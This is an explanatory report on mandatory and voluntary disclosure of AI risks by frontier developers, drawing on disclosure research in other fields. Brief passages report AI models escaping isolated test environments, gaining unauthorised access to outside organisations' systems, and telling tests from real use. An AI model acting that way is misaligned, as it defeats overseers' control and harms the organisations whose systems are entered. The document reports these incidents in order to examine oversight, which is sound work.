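# Public Disclosure of AI Risks as a Check on Developers: What It Achieves and Where It Falls Short

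## What risk information do AI developers hold, and who gets to see it?

Public disclosure of AI risks means making information about an AI system's dangers available to anyone, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all risk information starts out inside these companies. It covers test results, descriptions of safeguards, accounts of things that went wrong, and a developer's own estimate of how likely its models are to do serious damage.

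### Why developers know more than outsiders

A developer tests its own model, usually before anyone else has used it. Its staff see the failures, decide which ones to fix and choose the release date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that developers know which data went into training, which safety problems came up during development and how the model scored on internal tests, but do not disclose much of this information. They can have good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. Withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence.

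Outsiders cannot learn what developers know about a model's risks by building a copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Leading companies also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

Developers are the first to hold evidence about the risks of their unreleased models, and sometimes the only ones. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model at the time, and that staff were using both "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out step by step on its own). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions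 that it does not intend to release. No customer or legislator could have found Model 2 by testing Anthropic's products. In the same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules.

But developers' knowledge is limited too, and disclosure cannot reveal risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability. Bengio and colleagues report more broadly that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that some models can distinguish tests from real use.

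### What the documents contain

In a safety framework, a developer writes down which severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do at each level of risk. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. In the version of OpenAI's framework they summarise, a model rated "High" needs security controls and safeguards, and if one is rated "Critical", OpenAI halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

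Companies revise these rules often. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect in July. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise has to check which version applied at the time. Anthropic also admits lapses in the log, some of them small. In October 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

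A system card is published with a particular model and describes that model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two products are one model with different levels of protection. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

A risk report is broader, giving the developer's reasoned assessment of how much danger its models and their use now pose overall. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to one every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly available model, and internal models when Anthropic itself determines that they could add significant risk beyond that of the public ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case in numbered claims, such as that its models are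 unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and then lists ways the case could be wrong. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

Most press coverage led with that change of rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a later passage, in which Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to admit to them all. He approved, provided that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. The public cannot check this directly, and Anthropic had blacked out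 an entire appendix of the first such report, from February 2026.

Incident reports are accounts of events in which a model caused serious harm or came close to it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The evidence was already in Anthropic's files, which shows that a developer can hold risk information without being aware of it.

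Members of Congress wanted more information than the post contained, and complained in a letter that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the same office lists questions they thought Anthropic had only partly answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether these three incidents were the only ones.

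The last kind of document comes from an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or checks a developer's claims about risk. METR, a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's February argument about AI that automates AI research. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey that METR thought too small and too loosely worded to prove much.

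Readers of an evaluator's report also need to know the terms under which it was written, even if the developer never used the rights those terms gave it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of its August report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

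### Four ways out of the company

Developers publish much of this material voluntarily. Anthropic searched its old test records without an order from a regulator, and its risk reports began as a commitment in its own policy. A company that publishes by choice decides what to include, when to publish, and whether to continue.

Other publications exist because a law requires them. The main US example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legal definitions shape what such a document covers. The framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.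 Laws that aren't about AI can also require disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its risks to investors. When Anthropic did so, it told them that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

Under regulator-only reporting, a developer gives information to a government body that does not have to publish it. For example, an executive order by President Biden, since rescinded, required developers to give the federal government the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The public may benefit if officials act on this information, but it cannot see whether they do.

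Some information also reaches the public through leaks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, and that employees or others disclose information only in exceptional circumstances. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about the technology. Leaks can reveal what a company would never publish, but outsiders can't rely on them because they depend on someone willing to risk their career.

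### The case for telling outsiders

Researchers began to treat this as a distinct policy problem in the early 2020s. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) call good governance "in part an information problem". They consider reliable information far from sufficient for governing AI well, but close to necessary, as it is for keeping aircraft and medicines safe. They do not think developers' own statements are enough. Tobacco companies hid data on the harm their products did for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar temptations. Even an honest company will miss things, because a model can behave in more ways than its staff could test. They therefore want outsiders to have access to the models as well as the paperwork, control over their own methods, and freedom to report what they find.

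Early proposals differ on who should receive the information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending details of how a model was built to government only. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute their own reports, but not to the general public. They caution that reports could expose trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or invite lawsuits, and that malicious actors could exploit some of the contents. They add that a duty to hand over test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously.

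Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the public told. They had disagreed over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and found that they agreed about secrecy. In Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they argue that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible if the public, and even many experts, do not know what companies are building. Developers would:

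- tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it
- publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow
- publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where needed and no requirement for official approval.

The fourth measure was legal protection for employees who report dangers or breaches of the law.

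The two proposals differ because they have different aims. If the aim is for an official or a rival company to fix a danger, only people who can fix it need the information, and a smaller audience means fewer leaks. This depends on the government being able to understand what it receives, and Kolt and colleagues admit that governments would have to build this ability. But a confidential report to an agency does not help if the aim is for citizens to decide what the rules should be. The disclosure of Model 2 came close to the first item on Ball and Kokotajlo's list, but it appeared in a periodic report rather than when Anthropic first saw what the model could do.

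### The evidence dilemma

After the veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should proceed. Their California Report of June 2025 starts from what the first *International AI Safety Report* called the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its effects builds up. A legislature that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but if it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened and it may be too late to prevent more.

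Bommasani and colleagues propose disclosure as an intermediate step that lawmakers can require before they know which safeguards work. The published information would help lawmakers find out, at modest cost, since companies already gather much of it for their own use. The group recommends that policy often favour publication over confidential reporting, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm from a technology. It also allows for confidential reports to an agency or a certified auditor where the purpose calls for it.

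*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published that November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restated the argument after a year of SB 53. It describes the law as relying on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while empowering public bodies to check the claims. By then, risks that had been hypothetical when the law passed had been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws. The paper is more a guide to making the approach work than an outside test of it. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report.

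One objection is that disclosure may become a way to delay action while appearing to act. Bommasani and colleagues cite scholars who call this "transparency washing", meaning openness without any change in conduct. They reply that publication lets journalists, researchers and governments press for change together, and that someone should plan in advance how to use what is published, but the strength of this reply depends on how people use the documents.

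### Three uses of published information

One use of this information is to check whether developers do what they have promised or what the law requires. Watchdog nonprofits can compare a developer's safety framework with its system card and look for gaps. Journalists can check developers too, as The Next Web did with the contractor chats.

Citizens and the organisations that represent them can also use published facts about an incident to petition their legislators for a rule that would have prevented it.

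Public disclosure also helps people make informed choices without waiting for new laws. A business can pick a different model, an engineer can turn down a job, and an investor can decline to buy shares. Anderljung and colleagues expected better-informed users to choose better systems and put pressure on developers. To do this, people need information that lets them compare companies, and even a frank account from one developer about itself does not provide that.

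## How is publication supposed to restrain a developer?

Publishing a risk report restrains a developer when the developer expects to gain or lose something, such as customers, staff or political goodwill, because of how readers respond. Researchers who study disclosure laws have traced how that response comes about, and economists have studied when a company will publish bad news without a law that requires it.

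### The action cycle

Under a safety standard, a company must do what the standard requires, and under a tax it pays a known price for carrying on. A disclosure law does neither. The company stays free to behave as before, and lawmakers rely on other people to give it a reason to change. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, examined eight US disclosure systems, in fields from company accounts to restaurant hygiene, and called the sequence that follows publication the "action cycle". Applied to an AI developer, it has five steps once the information is out:

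1. Someone outside the company notices the information.
2. That person understands what it means.
3. They act on it, for example by switching to another model or writing to a legislator.
4. The developer perceives the action and connects it with the risk.
5. The developer changes course.

Any of these steps can fail. People can easily miss a disclosure because they have little time and look mainly where they are used to looking. Los Angeles restaurants must post their hygiene grades in the window, where customers see them just before deciding whether to go in. A system card, by contrast, appears on the developer's website, perhaps months before a hospital or a bank chooses which model to buy. Even journalists who opened Anthropic's August risk report mostly led with the new risk rating, not the gap in the filters.

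The public must also understand what a developer publishes. According to Fung and colleagues, most US shoppers do not know what "protein", "carbohydrate" or "calorie" means on a food label. Few are likely to understand a model's scores on a test of hacking ability any better. Journalists and campaign groups can explain the information, but they have interests of their own and make mistakes. A campaign group may exaggerate a danger to win members. Reporters covering factory pollution treated the weight of chemicals released as a measure of the danger to the public, which encouraged managers to reduce the weight instead of the danger.

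People who understand a risk also need a way to act on it. US rules requiring employers to label hazardous substances have had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to go to and little power to change their working conditions.

The last two steps happen inside the company. A cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales may conclude that a rival has better advertising. A developer that loses customers after publishing a worrying system card could similarly blame a rival's cheaper model. Even a company that understands why it lost customers may respond in a way that makes nobody safer, so Fung and colleagues distinguish disclosure that has effects from disclosure that is effective. If shoppers use food labels to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without achieving their purpose of reducing heart disease.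 Disclosure would likewise have an effect without improving safety if a developer rewrote an embarrassing passage in its safety framework but left the model unchanged.

The chance that all five steps succeed can be much lower than the chance that any one of them does. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five then succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If one step's success rate drops to 10%, the total falls to about 2%.

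More readers help, up to a point. With ten independent readers and the same 70% chance at each step, the probability that at least one notices, understands and acts is over 98%. The developer still has to perceive the action and change course, which lowers the overall probability to about 48%. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because ten complaints are harder to overlook than one. But watchdog groups mostly improve the first three steps, and whether the developer responds depends on what its readers can do to it.

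### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer cancels a subscription, an engineer resigns or an investor sells. Voice means complaining in order to change things, as members of Congress did when they wrote to Anthropic about its cybersecurity tests. Disclosure laws can support both. The American Prospect's review of Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* describes consumers who use the information to make smarter choices, and citizen groups and journalists who use it to publicise failures and push for improvements.

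Exit is hard for a company to ignore because the company loses revenue or staff. However, exit comes without an explanation, so the company can misread the reason for it, as the cereal maker does. A complaint includes a reason, but the company can ignore it unless someone with power over the company takes it up.

Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its most demanding critics. An AI safety researcher who resigns over a risk can no longer argue about it in internal meetings. And if every firm in an industry has the same fault, unhappy customers just switch from one to another, and each firm gains about as many as it loses.

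For the most severe AI risks, voice matters more than exit, because the harm can fall on people who were never customers. For example, a patient whose hospital goes offline in an AI-assisted cyberattack has no subscription to cancel but can still press for a change in the law.

### Changing before anything is published

Companies sometimes act before the cycle begins. Fung and colleagues report that US manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their figures first became public, and that food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became mandatory. Managers who want to protect sales or a reputation try to predict how people will react. The paper compares this with deterrence under ordinary regulation.

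An upcoming publication can also help environmental, safety or finance officers win support inside the company for improvements they have wanted for years. A safety team at an AI developer could similarly argue that the company should run a test before launch because readers would notice if it were missing from the system card.

This anticipatory effect could be the most valuable part of disclosure, since it prevents harm instead of reporting it, but it is hard to measure. If a developer fixes a fault before publication, the published document may not mention it, and a count of public scandals will miss it. A company can also credit disclosure for changes it would have made anyway.

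Managers must also believe that someone will read the report and respond. If several reports have no consequences, that belief will fade. A manager who expects bad publicity can also avoid finding out about risks in the first place, as Kolt and colleagues feared.

### Why silence might give a developer away

Some economists have argued that companies will disclose even without a law, because buyers assume the worst when a company stays silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may leave it unlabelled, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there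 are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". An unlabelled box therefore sells for the price of an empty one, so the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesperson who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesperson's best response is to withhold nothing.

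The public's assumptions about silent developers can push nearly all of them to publish, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. If every developer stays silent, the public assumes the average, 50, for all of them, so each developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 25, so everyone between 25 and 50 publishes too. The average of the remainder falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

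Taken at face value, this is an argument against disclosure laws. Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that requires disclosure, and in the apple example the law against lying is enough. The economic case for making AI developers publish therefore depends on how real audiences and companies differ from those in the model.

### When publishing costs something

One difference is that publishing has a cost, since a developer pays staff to prepare the document and may give away trade secrets or attract lawsuits. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard treatment, in which a company pays a fixed cost, c, to publish. Suppose c is in the same units as the safety score, so that a developer that scores 70 and pays 20 to publish ends up with the equivalent of 50.

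The next step is to find the developer that does equally well either way. Call its score T. If it publishes, it ends up with T − c. If it stays silent, the audience lumps it together with everyone below it, and their average is T/2. The two are equal when

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

Developers that score below 2c stay silent, so if c is 20, the threshold is 40. The public correctly assumes that silent developers score 20 on average, but it cannot tell a developer that scores 39 from one that scores 2.

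Now suppose that only a share of the audience, s, pays attention. The others don't read what developers publish or notice who is silent, and they assume 50 for everyone. Nothing the developer does will change their opinion, so they drop out of its decision. Among people who are paying attention, the developer at the threshold raises its standing from T/2 to T by publishing, a gain of T/2. Averaged over the whole audience, the gain is only s × T/2. Setting that equal to the cost gives

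s × T/2 = c, so T = 2c/s.

When c is 20 and half the audience is attentive, the threshold doubles from 40 to 80, and four in five developers stay silent. At 40% attention, the threshold reaches 100 and nobody publishes. So in this model, an inattentive public removes developers' reason to produce documents, as well as leaving them unread. A law that requires publication can replace that reason.

The result depends on what people overlook. *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) separates two kinds of inattention: ignoring what a company has published, and failing to draw any conclusion from its silence. The formula above assumes that inattentive people do both. Suppose instead that everyone reads whatever developers publish, but half the audience infers nothing from silence and still assumes a score of 50. Developers that score below about 33 will then stay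 silent even if publishing costs nothing. At that threshold, half the audience would put a silent developer at 50 and the more suspicious half would put it at about 17. The average is about 33, which is what the developer would get by publishing its true score.

In Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, more companies publish bad news when people ignore some of what is published, because publishing it does less damage, whereas fewer publish when people overlook silence. They cite psychological research finding that people respond more to things that happen than to things that fail to happen, which suggests that overlooking silence is the more common problem.

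A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Smith describes a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which outsiders cannot tell a company that is hiding bad results from one that has no results. Suppose one developer in five has not tested its model, and publishing is free. Developers with scores below about 31 can then stay silent and let the public think they might be among the untested. If half the developers have not tested, the threshold rises to about 41. Requiring every developer to run the tests would remove this excuse, but requiring them only to publish existing results would not.

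### What the argument takes for granted

Unravelling requires truthful claims that outsiders can check and compare. Grossman restricts the argument to truthful statements, reasoning that a seller who could cheaply prove a claim would guarantee it. A diamond's weight is easy to check, but the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is hard to check because nobody has defined "best". A developer's statement that its safeguards are strong is more like the doctor's claim.

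Outsiders must also be able to detect an omission. Milgrom points out that in the model, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of Anthropic's February risk report could at least see that an appendix was blacked out, but they have no such clue when a developer runs a test and never mentions it.

Long disclosures create a related problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts, and finds that the salesperson will report the most favourable ones. A wise buyer therefore assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Someone who reads only the summary of a long system card is in the same position and has reason to be just as suspicious.

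Comparability may be the hardest condition to meet. Frontier models have no agreed safety score, and a developer that chooses its own tests can pick ones that make its models look safe. Fung and colleagues argue that only government can require companies to use the same measures, format and timetable. This is a reason for a disclosure law even if companies already publish much voluntarily.

Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when nobody can check quality directly. The seller promises to pay if the product breaks down, and buyers distrust any seller who offers less than full coverage. This works for cars because everyone can see a breakdown, but it works less well for AI when the feared event has never happened or the damage would exceed what the developer could pay.

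### Do people distrust silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the central prediction in a laboratory. In a simple game, one participant (the sender) had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another (the receiver), who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more gullible, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

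The senders who kept quiet had therefore judged the receivers well. Shoppers seem to behave like the receivers. Fattier US salad dressings lost market share once labels became compulsory, whereas suspicious shoppers would already have avoided bottles that didn't list their fat content. Professional investors and specialist journalists may be harder to fool than either group, but even they get little of the feedback that improved the receivers' judgment, because outsiders seldom learn what a silent AI developer was holding back.

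A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Groups that score AI developers on transparency do something similar when they lower a company's score for information it doesn't disclose.

### Objections about trust and accountability

Some critics doubt that openness produces trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, that deception damages trust more than secrecy. People can still mislead the public after secrecy ends. Openness can even make people less candid. For example, employers write blander references when they know that the employee may read them. An AI developer's staff might also leave their doubts out of a risk assessment if they expected reporters to quote it.

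One reply is that a risk report also serves its purpose if it leads readers to trust a careless developer less. O'Neill could accept this, because she wants people to place their trust well and thinks this requires information they can check. Independent evaluators can do some of the checking, as METR did for Anthropic's February report.

The concern that publication discourages candour is harder to answer. Even a law that punishes false statements is difficult to enforce against vague ones. Companies may answer more frankly if they report only to a regulator, but citizens could not then judge those answers. Anthropic's admissions about its contractor filters show that a company can be candid in public, but they don't indicate what a less willing company would write.

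Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are more concerned with accountability, meaning that someone can make an organisation answer for what it does. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they set out ten limits of using transparency to govern algorithms. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and a company can hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. If they have no power over the organisation, it can carry on as before. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a study of social media, cites Ananny and Crawford on the related problem that an app can display signs of openness while giving users little or no way to verify them.

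Defenders of disclosure concede much of this. Fung and colleagues reject the idea that more information is always better, and the action cycle is partly an account of how disclosure fails. They would treat several of the ten limits as design flaws. A common format makes facts harder to hide, and specialist groups can read the documents on citizens' behalf.

Even well-designed disclosure usually needs help from other rules to give readers power. Fung told CommonWealth Beacon that mortgages also needed more traditional regulation, partly because some of the trouble began well before a borrower saw any paperwork. Rules on lending discrimination show how disclosure and regulation can work together. US banks must publish data on whom they lend to, community groups have used the data to press for fairer lending, and regulators consider it when a bank asks to merge with another. The banks had to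 listen because they needed regulators' approval to merge. Ananny and Crawford's objection still holds if the readers of an AI developer's disclosures control nothing the developer needs, such as revenue, staff or legal permission.

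## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other fields?

For decades, governments have required organisations to publish information about risks, and researchers have measured what followed. US water suppliers broke fewer health rules after they had to disclose. Factories reported releasing far fewer toxic chemicals, though it is hard to know how much of the fall was real or what caused it. When two states published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons took on healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse.

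### Drinking water

The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from drinking water. Since the late 1990s, US law has required community water suppliers to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

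*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated this analysis for the whole country, with about 46,900 suppliers. The law requires more of bigger suppliers. Those with up to 500 customers only have to provide a report on request, while larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also post it online. The study matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it and compared how their records changed once reporting began in 1998. Suppliers that had to publish committed 0.039 fewer health violations a year, a fall of about a third from the average of 0.119. The improvement lasted for all four years the study covered. Mailing the report or posting it online had no consistent extra effect.

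Suppliers had been reporting violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for many years before 1998, but the improvement came when the public was told as well.

Pressure from customers probably does not explain the effect, because nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies and the effect did not vary clearly with customers' income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that measuring and reporting led suppliers to improve how they worked, although they had no data to test this. Fear of embarrassment might also fit the evidence. Either way, a disclosure law can apparently change conduct even if few people read the documents, so it does not always depend on the action cycle.

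The violation data have gaps. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Earlier research had also found that some suppliers chose when or where to take samples to avoid finding violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did check whether suppliers were using more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can create by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign of this, but by-product violations were so rare that they could have missed a small increase.

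### Toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Factories that release more than a set amount of any listed chemical must report it to the EPA, which publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. No earlier records exist, so researchers cannot tell whether releases were already falling.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted when the EPA released its first figures on toxic releases in June 1989. Shares in companies that had reported releases did worse than the wider market's movements would predict, so investors had evidently learned something new from the figures.

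In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui points out that the common belief in the Toxics Release Inventory's success rested mainly on studies of share prices, which can fall without factories becoming cleaner. The paper examines oil refineries plant by plant to find out whether disclosure caused the reductions in emissions. Using data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009, *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) found that a plant's emissions received more press coverage if there were more newspapers nearby, so a plant in an area without a local paper has less reason to worry about its figures.

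The figures may also be wrong, because factories report on themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reported figures with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the air. It also tested the figures against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many real datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern. Better rules may make reports more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same test to lead reports from before and after the EPA changed its rules in 2001, and found signs of improvement.

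Errors can make a company look worse as well as better. A ProPublica reporter investigated emissions in Portland that the inventory showed to be dangerous. The figures were public on the EPA's website but had caused no outcry. The reporter found that the figures were false.

### Restaurant hygiene

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998. In a 2003 paper, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

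The 20% figure became one of the most influential results in the field. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 places around the world that later adopted grading. In 61% of the debates they found, someone cited the fall in illness as a reason for adopting it. Fung, Graham and Weil, whose action cycle is described above, also used Los Angeles as their model of good disclosure.

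Ho and colleagues had wanted to build on the result, but after extending the hospital data from five years to 26, they concluded that it does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state a few years before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading started. When the researchers applied the 2003 method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Once they corrected this and used the neighbouring counties for comparison, the effect disappeared.

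In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles fell sharply compared with central and northern California, but they accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is not statistically significant. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, but Ho and colleagues had tested for this spillover and found no significant evidence of it. The health benefit is therefore unproven. The findings about inspection scores and customers still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them.

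Other research also suggests that customers respond when they see a score at the right moment. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and an alert for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive another.

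A clear restaurant grade is informative only if the inspections behind it are reliable. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that San Diego's grades had become inflated and that New York's inspectors scored restaurants inconsistently.

### Heart surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart-bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look worse for taking hard cases. But a surgeon can see things about a patient that no adjustment accounts for, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

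Early studies found that bypass patients in New York had become much less likely to die. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) suspected that these studies were misleading because they followed only patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on will fall even if nobody receives better care. The study therefore followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons' preferences have little influence on who is admitted. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere.

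New York and Pennsylvania carried out more bypass operations, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among people who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%. Hospital spending also rose. Earlier studies had looked only at people who had bypass surgery, and in that group the results were again good, with deaths within a year down by about one percentage point.

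The report cards had some benefits. Severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still conclude, from data ending in 1994, that the report cards did more harm than good, "at least in the short run". A 2012 blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores*, summarises research suggesting that public report cards improve care but also encourage surgeons to choose their patients, and that private ones do neither.

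### Conflicts of interest

Some laws require people to disclose conflicts of interest, as when a doctor tells a patient about payments from a drug company. An AI developer that assesses the safety of its own product has a similar conflict. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing a conflict can make matters worse.

They asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers gained from high guesses saw a note, in bold type, explaining how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average. The results below come from Cain's dissertation, which covers 147 participants.

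| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice above adviser's own estimate | Guesser's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

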